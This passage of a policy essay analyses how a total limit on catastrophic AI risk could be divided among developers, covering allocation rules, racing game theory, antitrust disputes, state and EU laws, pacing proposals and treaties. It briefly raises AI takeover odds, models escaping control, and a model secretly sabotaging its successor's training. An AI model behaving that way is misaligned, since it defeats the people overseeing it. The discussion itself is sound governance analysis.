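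About 40 rocket stages a year re-enter uncontrolled. If each just met the limit, together they would injure or kill somebody about once in 250 years. The actual risk is higher, because an estimated 80% of the stages that came down between 2010 and 2020 exceeded the limit. Byers and colleagues estimate around a 10% chance of at least one casualty per decade if operators don't change their practices.

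Regulators often waived the limit when it was expensive to meet. The US Air Force did so for 37 of its 66 launches between 2011 and 2018, arguing that replacing the rockets would cost too much. NASA waived it for a 2015 launch with an estimated risk of 1 in 600. The total therefore rose both because nobody had capped it and because many sources exceeded their individual limits.

The risk also falls mostly on people who have little say in it. Byers and colleagues calculate that a rocket stage is at least three times as likely to re-enter over the latitudes of Jakarta, Dhaka or Lagos as over those of Washington, Beijing or Moscow. They want the countries most at risk to demand controlled re-entries, in which the operator steers the stage into a remote ocean. This uses extra fuel and could put a commercial operator at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same.

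Satellites could make the total grow much faster. GAO's *Large Constellations of Satellites* (2022) reports almost 5,500 active satellites in spring 2022 and cites an estimate that operators would launch another 58,000 by 2030. FAA's report to Congress, *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), puts expected casualties from falling space objects at 0.072 in 2021. By 2035 the figure could reach 0.61 a year, or about one person every two years. If each re-entry carried a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, 6,100 re-entries a year would produce that total without any satellite breaking its limit.

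The forecast depends heavily on whether pieces of SpaceX's Starlink satellites reach the ground. If they do, Starlink would account for more than 85% of the risk in 2035. SpaceX says the satellites burn up completely and called the analysis "deeply flawed" (Geo News, 2023). The FAA accepts that the rise in risk would be minimal if SpaceX is right, and recommends settling the question. An AI regulator could easily be in the same position, with most of the estimated risk depending on whether one developer's claims about its own safeguards are true.

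The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American commercial satellites, asked whether it should limit the combined risk of a constellation. Operators of large constellations preferred a limit per satellite, while other respondents preferred a limit on the total. By the time of the FAA's report, the commission had not set a limit on the total. The FAA lists questions that such a limit would raise. The regulator could allocate each year's allowance in the order applicants apply, or divide it equally among them, which would require them all to apply at the start of the year. It could also use an average over several years. It would have to decide whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it re-enters. The FAA has no authority over foreign operators that launch from abroad, so an American limit would cover only part of the total.

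### The formula for a developer limit

For AI developers with equal and independent risks, the developer limit follows from the combination formula. If T is the total limit and n the number of developers, each developer may run a risk of at most:

r = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n)

| Developers | Limit for each under a total limit of 2% a year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.40% |
| 6 | 0.34% |
| 10 | 0.20% |
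| 20 | 0.10% |

In the running example, the five developers at 0.9% would each have to cut their risk by more than half. Dividing 2% by the number of developers gives almost the same limits and is safer, because it keeps the total within 2% however the risks depend on one another.

The shares can be unequal. If a developer gets a fraction w of the total, its limit is 1 − (1 − T)^w, and the limits combine to exactly T as long as the fractions add up to one. If T is 2%, a developer with half the total could run a risk of 1.0%, and one with an eighth could run 0.25%.

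A regulator who knows how the risks are related can set a more accurate limit. The next table shows the highest limit that can apply equally to each of five developers.

| How the risks are related | Limit for each developer |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.40% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from one shared flaw | 0.67% |
| Attackers use only the model that helps them most, and any one is enough | 2% |
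| Independent, with another 1% from interactions between developers' agents | 0.20% |

Dividing the total makes little sense when attackers can freely switch to the least protected model, so in that case a regulator should hold every developer to the same standard. The higher limit for a shared flaw is harder to defend, because it would permit a larger risk that all five fail together, as banks that hold the same assets can. The risk from interacting agents can't be attributed to any single developer, so the regulator has to subtract it from the total before dividing the rest.

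### What happens when a new developer arrives

When a sixth developer enters, the limit for the other five falls from 0.40% to 0.34%. Each has to cut its risk by about a sixth, even though its own models have not changed. With ten developers, the limit is half what it was with five. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) observed that only a handful of companies were developing frontier AI, because it requires so much computing power, money and expertise, but that it was unclear whether this would last.

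Existing developers would have a reason to lobby against newcomers, and a newcomer could force expensive changes on its rivals just by registering. A reserve would avoid both problems until it ran out. If the regulator divides the 2% into eight shares of 0.25%, gives out five and keeps three, then three more developers can enter without affecting anyone else's limit. The first five have to meet 0.25% instead of 0.40% from the start, but the public bears a risk of only about 1.3% while the reserve is unused. The aviation regulators' assumption of 100 failure conditions works the same way, since a designer can know the limit for one failure without counting the rest.

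A ninth developer would still exceed the reserve. The regulator would have to refuse it, wait for another developer to leave, or shrink all the shares. Shrinking the shares is easier if they expire every year, because developers can't claim a permanent right to the risk they were once allowed. The EPA's risk cup similarly depended on the agency's power to restrict uses it had already approved.

Each developer would also have to divide its own share. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that sets maximum risks for a single organisation's datasets, hardware and models, with continually updated estimates of how much each is using. A developer with a limit of 0.40% and four models could allow each model 0.10%. To launch a fifth, it would then have to improve the safeguards on the others or withdraw one.

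### Rules for dividing the total

Equal shares are simple, but developers differ greatly in size. Suppose one large developer has half of all users, four small ones have an eighth each, and all five want to run a risk of 0.9%.

| Rule | Developer limits | What it rewards | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.40% each | Counting as a separate developer | Developers with many users |
| Shares by number of users | 1.0% for the large one, 0.25% for each small one | Growth | Small and new developers |
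| First come, first served | 0.9% for the first two, 0.2% for the third, nothing for the others | Speed | Latecomers, however careful |
| Auction | Whatever each developer buys | Wealth and cheap safety improvements | Developers with little money |

Equal shares would require the large developer to be four times as safe per user as the small ones. That is unreasonable for accidents that become more common with use, such as harmful medical advice, but makes more sense for a model escaping control, which can happen without millions of users. Equal shares also waste some of the total if a small developer needs only 0.1%. A large developer would be tempted to buy a small rival and keep it as a separate company to gain the rival's share.

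Dividing the limit by number of users suits accident risk better, but it gives every developer another reason to grow quickly. Basing shares on past risk would be worse, because the developers that had been most careless would receive the largest shares. Shares could in principle reflect how much each developer benefits society, but developers would then compete to exaggerate their benefits.

First come, first served is the easiest rule to administer, but probably the worst for frontier AI. Giving the whole allowance to whoever finishes first would intensify the race between developers, and could shut out a later developer that offered the same service at a tenth of the risk.

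Auctions and trading have the strongest economic case. In an auction, developers bid for permits that each allow a certain amount of risk, and in a trading system they can resell the permits. Suppose developers A and B each run a risk of 0.9% and hold permits for 0.4%. Cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points costs A $10 million and B $50 million. If each cuts its risk by 0.5 points, they spend $300 million in total. If B instead buys permits for 0.3 points from A, then A cuts its risk to 0.1% and B to 0.7%. Their risks still add up to 0.8%, but the cuts cost only $180 million.

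This saving depends on accurate estimates. If A's actual risk is 0.5%, not the estimated 0.1%, the two risks add up to 1.2% after the trade. Such mistakes would be common among sellers, because a developer that underestimates its own risk believes it has permits to spare. A developer can also profit from an underestimate by selling the permits it appears not to need.

An auction would not reliably give permits to the developers that benefit society most, because a developer can also justify a high bid with profits it expects to take from competitors. A developer that hopes to dominate the industry might outbid everyone. An auction would, however, raise money that a government could use to compensate the people at risk or pay for defences against epidemics and cyberattacks.

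For a handful of developers whose risks nobody can measure well, the best starting point seems to be equal shares of the limit, with some held in reserve. The shares would be renewed every year and couldn't be sold. This would be inefficient, and large developers could fairly complain. But it wouldn't reward speed, and a developer that can't sell the unused part of its share gains less from a low estimate of its risk. The regulator could allow trading later if estimates became reliable enough.

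### Whether AI risk can be measured well enough to divide

A regulator can divide a total limit among developers only if it can tell how much of the limit each one is using. Radiation seems much better suited to this than AI. It has an agreed unit, and ICRP assumes that each increase in dose adds a proportional risk, so doses from different sources can be added together. Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to define AI risk so that it stays comparable and reflects accumulation across the industry.

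But regulators usually estimate the public's radiation doses, using models of how radioactive material travels and how people live, rather than measuring them directly. ICRP's dose models contain uncertain values, which ICRP fixes by convention and treats as exact for regulatory purposes. Compliance depends on the dose to an imaginary "Reference Person". AI developers could similarly adopt one standard risk model with fixed assumptions about, say, how many groups attempt a biological attack each year. Their risk estimates would then at least be comparable.

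A convention of this kind would be much less trustworthy for AI. ICRP can correct its assumptions using studies of people exposed to radiation, and its estimates of cancer risk barely changed between 1990 and 2007. There have been no AI catastrophes to learn from, and attackers, unlike radiation, adapt to safeguards. An error in the standard model would also affect every developer at once.

The dose limit is also less relevant to AI than the comparison with radiation suggests, because it applies only to doses that people are certain to receive from planned activities, such as a plant's routine discharges. ICRP treats accidents separately, as "potential exposures", and asks designers to estimate their probability and add suitable safeguards. An AI catastrophe resembles a reactor accident far more than a routine discharge, so radiation protection offers no tested way to divide this kind of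 risk among developers.

A regulator could allow for errors with a safety factor, as the EPA does for children. If estimates may be three times too low, each developer with a limit of 0.40% would have to show an estimated risk below about 0.13%. This helps only if the regulator knows roughly how large the errors are. It doesn't help against a danger nobody has thought of, because the estimate for that danger is zero, whatever the safety factor.

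### Dividing something easier to measure

Another response is to divide something a regulator can count instead of risk. The most plausible substitutes are capability, training compute, the number of large training runs, and autonomy, meaning how much models do without human approval.

| Stand-in | What a regulator could divide | Where it parts from risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The number of models above a certain level of ability | Safeguards don't count, and models below the level can be dangerous together |
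| Training compute | A yearly total of computing operations | Better methods produce more capable models from the same compute |
| Large training runs | A yearly number of runs above a certain size | One run may be far more dangerous than another |
| Autonomy | The hours that AI agents work without human approval | People can misuse a model that has no autonomy at all |

Capability is the measure closest to risk but the hardest to divide, because the abilities of different models can't simply be summed. Two models' skills may complement each other or overlap. Koessler and colleagues also found it unclear whether developers' capability thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level, even for one developer.

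Compute is easy to add up, but it does not measure the quality of safeguards. Suppose two developers use the same amount of compute, but one's safeguards stop 99% of malicious users and the other's stop 80%. The second lets through 20 times as many, yet both count equally toward the total. A limit on total compute would therefore give a developer no reason to choose better safeguards over more efficient training. The limit would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, after three years the same total would be enough to train eight times as many models at that level.

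A limit on autonomy would address loss of control and interacting agents more directly than the other stand-ins do. But developers could satisfy it by having an employee approve thousands of actions without reading them. It would also restrict an agent that sorts photographs as much as one that runs a company's network, unless the regulator weighted hours of autonomous operation by the damage each agent could do. ICRP uses similar weights to compare types of radiation, but it derives them from biological data, whereas a regulator of AI agents would have to rely mostly on judgement.

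Limiting the number of sources is more useful when combined with a limit on the risk from each. Re-entry regulators limited the risk of each event but not the number of events, so the total kept growing. If every new frontier model could add at most 0.1% to the yearly risk, a limit of 20 models in service would keep the total to about 2%, and anyone could check the count. The 0.1% would still be an estimate. If every model's actual risk were three times that, the total would be about 5.8%, but without a limit on the number of models it could keep rising toward 100%.

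## Agreements and laws that could limit the total

Dividing a total risk limit among developers is useful only if they agree to their shares or somebody imposes them. To judge any such arrangement, it helps to ask whether it covers every relevant developer, limits the total, and adjusts when a new developer arrives, and whether anyone can verify compliance and stop a breach.

### Why developers may not limit the total themselves

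Suppose developers A and B each have a new model that they could release now or hold back until its safeguards are better. If both release or both hold back, they split the market and each earns 60. If only one releases, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Each release also risks a catastrophe that would cost both developers 1,000, for instance because governments would shut down the industry.

If each release carries a 1% risk, it lowers every developer's expected payoff by 10. The table shows the payoffs after this reduction, with A's first.

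| Risk of 1% per release | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 70 |
| A goes ahead | 70, 10 | 40, 40 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by going ahead whatever B does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if B holds back, and 40 instead of 10 if B goes ahead. The same is true for B, so both go ahead and each gets 40, although each would have got 60 if both had held back.

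If the risk is 3%, each release costs each developer 30.

| Risk of 3% per release | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | −10, 50 |
| A goes ahead | 50, −10 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, because 60 is better than 50. But if B goes ahead, A still prefers to go ahead, because 0 is better than −10. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each developer would hold back if it were sure that the other would.

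The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk passes 2%. A developer gains an extra 20 by going ahead alone, so the risk deters it only if its expected loss is more than 20, which is 2% of the 1,000 it would lose in a catastrophe. Above 4%, each developer would hold back whatever the other did. In general, the dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk passes the gain from going ahead alone divided by the developer's own loss in a catastrophe.

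This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. If a catastrophe killed 100,000 people but each developer lost only 200, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reached 10%. At the running example's risk of 0.9%, each developer would have to lose more than about 2,200 in a catastrophe before either would hold back for its own sake. A law could change the game by making developers pay more for a catastrophe or by reducing what they gain from going ahead alone.

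Even in the assurance game, developers may fail to cooperate. With the numbers in the second table, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If there are five developers and a single defector would leave the others behind, each has to be about 84% confident that any given one of the others will hold back. The developers also have to agree about the risk. A developer that puts it at 1% will go ahead even if the others put it at 3%, and the others then have a reason to follow. Such disagreements are likely when estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

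Cooperation is easier if the same developers face the choice repeatedly. In the first table, a developer that breaks an agreement gains 10 once, but loses 20 in every later round if its rival then stops cooperating. Breaking the agreement therefore leaves the developer worse off on average if the chance of another round is always above one in three. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that risk assessments trusted by every developer could allow them to de-escalate gradually through this kind of cooperation. The group considers this very fragile, because any one developer could defect and restart the race. Cooperation would also fail if a single breach gave the defector a permanent lead, since its rivals would have no later round in which to punish it.

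### Promises that depend on competitors

In July 2026, Anthropic had three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
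| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise to hold back if its competitors do suits an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to hold back as long as the others do. If every developer made the same promise and could prove that it was keeping it, none would gain by breaking it. But each developer could also wait for the others to provide evidence first.

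The promise also lapses if a single competitor is careless. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of making a strong argument for safety, the chance that all four would make one is only 41%. The commitments to delay therefore don't cover a close race in which at least one developer has weak safeguards, which is probably when the total risk is highest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

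Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more ambitious. It thinks the best way to implement them is probably to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers don't gravitate to the most lenient country. An agreement could also make some precautions unnecessary. For example, developers under the same credible rules would not have to guard their models against theft by each other, only by everyone else.

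Such a system could cover every relevant developer and stop one whose argument was inadequate. It would still lack a total limit, though.

### Joint testing and the antitrust obstacle

Developers can lower the total risk by working together, even without agreeing on a limit. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other options, including reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety research, and common technical standards. Sharing reports is particularly useful against failures with a common cause. For example, Anthropic's discovery of the fault at Irregular led to a repair for other developers. None of these measures stops a developer from taking more risk.

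An agreement between developers to pause or slow down could limit the total risk, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

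Felstead expects most joint testing and information sharing to be lawful under that weighing. A joint pause carries more legal risk because it restricts output. He applies the law to four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers pause work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
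| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because they have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between them | High, because they agree to restrict output |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who alerts all of them when any model fails | Uncertain, because one developer's failure still restricts the others |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for pausing as the law requires |

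The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 prevents courts from treating joint research as automatically illegal under antitrust law, and it limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests an antitrust exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

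Until December 2024, US antitrust agencies also had guidelines that presumed some collaborations to be lawful. One test was that the participants together held no more than 20% of the market. Another, for research, was that at least three independent efforts remained outside the collaboration. An agreement that succeeded in limiting the total risk would fail both tests, because it would have to include all the important developers.

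Developers that divided a limit on total risk among themselves would face a similar problem. A court might see shares of a 2% limit as a cartel's production quotas, especially if a larger share let a developer release more models.

### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

The legal question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: independent evaluators would work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's, developers would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would then cooperate globally. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so developers could discuss joint limits on pace. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours.

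*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, stresses that Amodei wants to slow development, not halt it. Embedded evaluators would help to verify compliance, and Anthropic has since given METR staff this kind of access. But nobody has set a limit for the evaluators to enforce. And if developers took twice as long to release the same models with the same safeguards, the total risk would rise more slowly but still reach the same level. Slowing down helps if developers and the public use the extra time to improve their defences.

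Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called. They argue that the four companies agreed to slow down together, which could leave subscribers with worse products for the same price. The executives publicly endorsed the idea, but a court would still have to find that they made an agreement. The plaintiffs don't object to one developer slowing down alone, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*.

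Officials were sceptical of special treatment under antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect established companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet developers that had concerns. The department was reportedly considering guidance. In 2014, the two agencies issued a similar statement to reassure companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. That statement is a good precedent for exchanging warnings about dangerous model behaviour, but not for agreeing on release dates.

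Antitrust specialists were still debating the matter in November. Most of those consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that regulators may have no authority to trade competition for safety. This expert cited a 1978 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for engineers who had banned competitive bidding. Guidance would also leave developers exposed to private lawsuits like the one in September.

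Other lawyers are more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers have described their plans badly, and that if they had agreed on common safety protocols, slower releases could have been a side effect instead of the purpose.

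The same report describes a European case in which carmakers that had cooperated on technology to reduce emissions agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A safety agreement among AI developers could similarly turn a common developer limit into a target. If each agreed to run a risk of 0.40% and not to compete by offering anything safer, the total would stay at 2% even when they could cheaply reduce it.

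Critics also suspect the developers' motives. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026). The French developer Mistral accused some established companies of using the moment to consolidate their position. A slowdown could still be wise, because companies can have selfish reasons for a policy that would also protect the public. But these suspicions are a good reason not to let the largest developers decide who may join an agreement and what newcomers must do.

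### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would in effect police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

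Outside auditors could make the companies' claims more reliable. But Amazon and Microsoft are not signatories, nor is any Chinese developer. Good controls at each company also don't cap the companies' combined risk.

### What state and EU laws limit

A legal requirement avoids the antitrust problem and can bind developers that would not sign a voluntary agreement. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

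SB 53 requires these developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. If a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore gives some legal force to a developer's risk limit, but lets the developer choose that limit. A developer with a strict framework could pay a penalty for conduct that a competitor's weaker framework allows.

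The law's definition of catastrophic risk also concerns one developer at a time, since it covers only what that developer's own models might contribute to a disaster. If five developers each had a framework that allowed a 0.9% risk a year and a sixth joined them with the same limit, the sixth would have to publish its own framework, but the others would not have to change theirs. The total risk would rise from 4.4% to 5.3% a year without anyone breaking the law.

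SB 53 brings together some information about different developers. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report that combines information about incidents across developers. The report could reveal a common cause that no developer had noticed alone. But it is a record of incidents, and a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of whether the risk was 0.1% or 5%.

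New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. One public body will therefore oversee several developers, which a limit on total risk would require, but the Act's duties still apply to each developer separately.

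The EU's AI Act has stronger enforcement. A developer whose model passes the threshold of 10^25 operations must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, could affect the whole EU market or society, and could spread widely. The European Commission can itself evaluate a model, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to withdraw the model.

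In the EU AI Act, "systemic" refers to how far the effects of a model could spread, not to the combined risk from all developers. Under the Code of Practice, each developer decides whether the risks from its own models are acceptable. The rules apply to a new developer as soon as its model is large enough, but the limits on other developers don't become stricter as a result.

These laws regulate each developer's conduct and don't limit the combined risk from all of them. They could still lower the total by making individual developers more careful. They also provide much of what a limit on total risk would need, including a list of large developers, regular reports and, in the EU, the power to withdraw a model.

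### Proposals to pace the American frontier

More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't set a limit. A week later, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to control the pace domestically. Under the proposal, the government would start with the simplest, then choose between limits on computing power and limits on the models used for research, and later move to a limit on risk.

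| Option | How it works | Main weakness as a limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Developers spend all their computing power on serving outside customers | Existing models remain in use |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% goes to outside customers and 25% to published safety research | The remaining 5% grows with each developer and each newcomer |
| Older models for research | Developers may use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research | The rule doesn't limit how many developers do so |
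| Risk threshold | Outside assessors estimate each developer's risk, which must stay below a limit | The limit depends on accurate estimates |

The rule on computing power is easier to check than a rule on risk. A developer with 100,000 chips, for example, would use 70,000 to serve customers, 25,000 for safety research and at most 5,000 to make its models more capable. Auditors might struggle to tell safety research from research that improves a model's abilities, so the AI Futures Project would have developers publish most of the code and results. If a developer misused the 25,000 chips to make its models more capable, its competitors would then get those advances for free.

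Developers could try to get around the rule by having a customer generate training data and sell it back to them. The proposal would therefore ban them from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers. But a developer that doubled its number of chips could still double its research on capabilities, so the government would have to keep adjusting the shares. The group suggests basing these adjustments on regular measurements of what the models can do.

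If AI research were restricted to older models, a new model that secretly pursued its own aims could not sabotage the training of its successor for at least nine months, which would give people time to discover the problem. The restriction would also slow progress most when each generation of models was much better than the last. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

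The proposed risk threshold comes closest to deriving each developer's limit from a limit on the total. The AI Futures Project supposes, as an example, that AI could advance in 18 months from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if developers go at full speed, and thinks regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing that 40% among three developers over the 18 months gives each an average limit of roughly 1% per month.

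The combination formula gives roughly the same figure. Three developers that each run an independent risk of 1% a month for 18 months have a combined risk of 42%. The combined risk would rise to 60% with five developers, or with three if the dangerous period lasted 30 months, which is a real possibility because pacing is meant to prolong it. To keep the total risk the same, the monthly limit therefore has to fall as developers join or the period gets longer. For example, five developers would each need a limit of about 0.57% to keep the total at 40% over 18 months.

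The AI Futures Project calls its limit "enormously high". Three developers, each at 1% a month, would together create a risk of about 30% a year. That is 15 times the total limit in the running example, and the outcome would be far worse than most catastrophes. The group chose its limit as the lowest level it thought the United States could achieve alone, not as a level the public should accept. It would also let the government relax the limit if China sped up, so the total risk would depend on a competitor's behaviour, as it does under the marginal-risk clauses in developers' policies.

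A risk threshold would reward developers for any precaution that worked, including a safer but less efficient design, whereas a limit on computing power rewards only slowing down. But a risk threshold relies on the judgement of a few assessors. Developers would press them for low estimates, and a government could press them to overstate the risk from a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project considers rules on computing power harder to abuse because they apply to every company equally and violations are easier to prove.

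### Rivals abroad

An American limit would not cover Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that they are four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because they learn much from American models and methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the lag at around six months. These rough estimates suggest that the United States could slow down alone for some months, but not for the decades that Scher and colleagues think safety work might take.

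Racing ahead might not preserve the American lead. American developers cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined state, so China might obtain dangerous capabilities soon after the United States developed them. A slowdown could plausibly leave the United States with a larger lead, but only if developers used the time to improve their security.

The effect of an American pause on the total risk also depends on how careful foreign developers would be if they took the lead. The total might not change if they were as careful as the Americans they overtook, but if they were much less careful, the pause could eventually raise it, especially the risk of losing control of the most capable system. An agreement between countries would avoid this problem, but more governments would have to agree and verify that the others complied.

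### Treaties to supervise or halt development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Countries would agree on a compute threshold above which a developer must undergo audits of its models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

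The review behind this proposal found that earlier plans would begin regulation at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, which differ by a factor of 10,000. Most of these thresholds are below the EU's, and the lower ones would cover far more developers. Several plans would revise their thresholds regularly as training methods improve.

Auditors can pause development only if they recognise an unacceptable risk. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss Righetti's point that a model that can answer biology questions may be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A government might therefore hesitate to stop an expensive project because of a test result. Righetti would design tests that could persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial to see whether novices succeed with a model's help.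 Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe.

The treaty would be better suited than separate national laws to limiting total risk, because one network could compare the audits of every large developer. But the countries would still have to agree on an acceptable total and divide it.

Some of the plans in the review avoid dividing the total risk among developers by moving the most dangerous work to a single international laboratory. There would be no separate risks to add up and no commercial race. But one institution would control an extremely powerful technology, and no independent competitor could expose its mistakes. A laboratory with a 2% annual risk would also be no safer than two companies at about 1% each.

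Scher and colleagues propose a more drastic agreement to halt work towards superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. The coalition would also restrict research that could reduce the computing power needed to produce superintelligence.

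Governments would verify compliance by monitoring the specialised chips that large training runs require. They would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find secret projects, and members could use sanctions to bring reluctant countries into the agreement.

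A halt would deal with new entrants better than a developer limit would. Newcomers could not train frontier models, so the agreement would not have to make room for them. A halt would also remove the difficult task of estimating how dangerous each new model is. But it would not reduce the risk from models that people already use. If five developers' existing models carried a combined risk of 4.4% a year, the public would still face that risk until safeguards improved or somebody withdrew the models.

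Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would have serious drawbacks. While it lasted, people would go without the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps including medical advances. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the powers needed to enforce the agreement could help authoritarian governments. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of superintelligence, which they think would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods. Someone who puts that chance at one in a million would weigh the drawbacks very differently. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

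### The five questions applied

The table compares the main arrangements. An arrangement "adjusts for entrants" if it stops a newcomer from raising the total; making the newcomer follow the same rules is not enough.

| Arrangement | Covers all relevant developers | Limits the total | Adjusts for entrants | Verifies compliance | Can stop a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments | No, only Anthropic | No | No | Partly, through a yearly outside review of procedures | Only if Anthropic stops itself |
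| Joint testing and information sharing | No, only participants | No | No | Partly, through tests of each other's models | No |
| White House Accord | No, only signatories | No | No | Partly, through outside auditors | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large developers within reach of state law | No | No | Partly, through reports | Penalties, mostly after the event |
| EU AI Act | Those that offer large models in the EU | No | No | Yes, the Commission can evaluate models | Yes, within the EU |
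| US risk threshold | American developers | Only for a fixed number of developers and months | Only if the government lowers the limit | Yes, through assessors inside companies | Yes, if a law gives the government that power |
| Conditional treaty | Those in member countries | Only if members agree on a total | Only if members adjust the shares | Yes, through audits | Yes, by pausing development |
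| Halt to superintelligence | Nearly all, if the coalition succeeds | It limits the growth from larger models | Yes, by prohibiting large training runs | Yes, through chips and inspections | Yes, if members enforce it |

A government could extend existing law to limit total risk without first negotiating a treaty. It could require a standard numerical risk estimate from every large developer, choose the maximum total, and recalculate each developer's limit every year. Developers would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with competitors, so they would not need an antitrust exemption for the limit itself.

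The government would also have to account for developers it cannot regulate. Suppose foreign developers add an independent risk of 0.8% a year. To keep the total to 2%, the government could allow each of five domestic developers only about 0.24%, instead of 0.40%. If the foreign risk alone exceeded 2%, no domestic limit could keep the total to 2%, and the government would have to rely on diplomacy or better defences.
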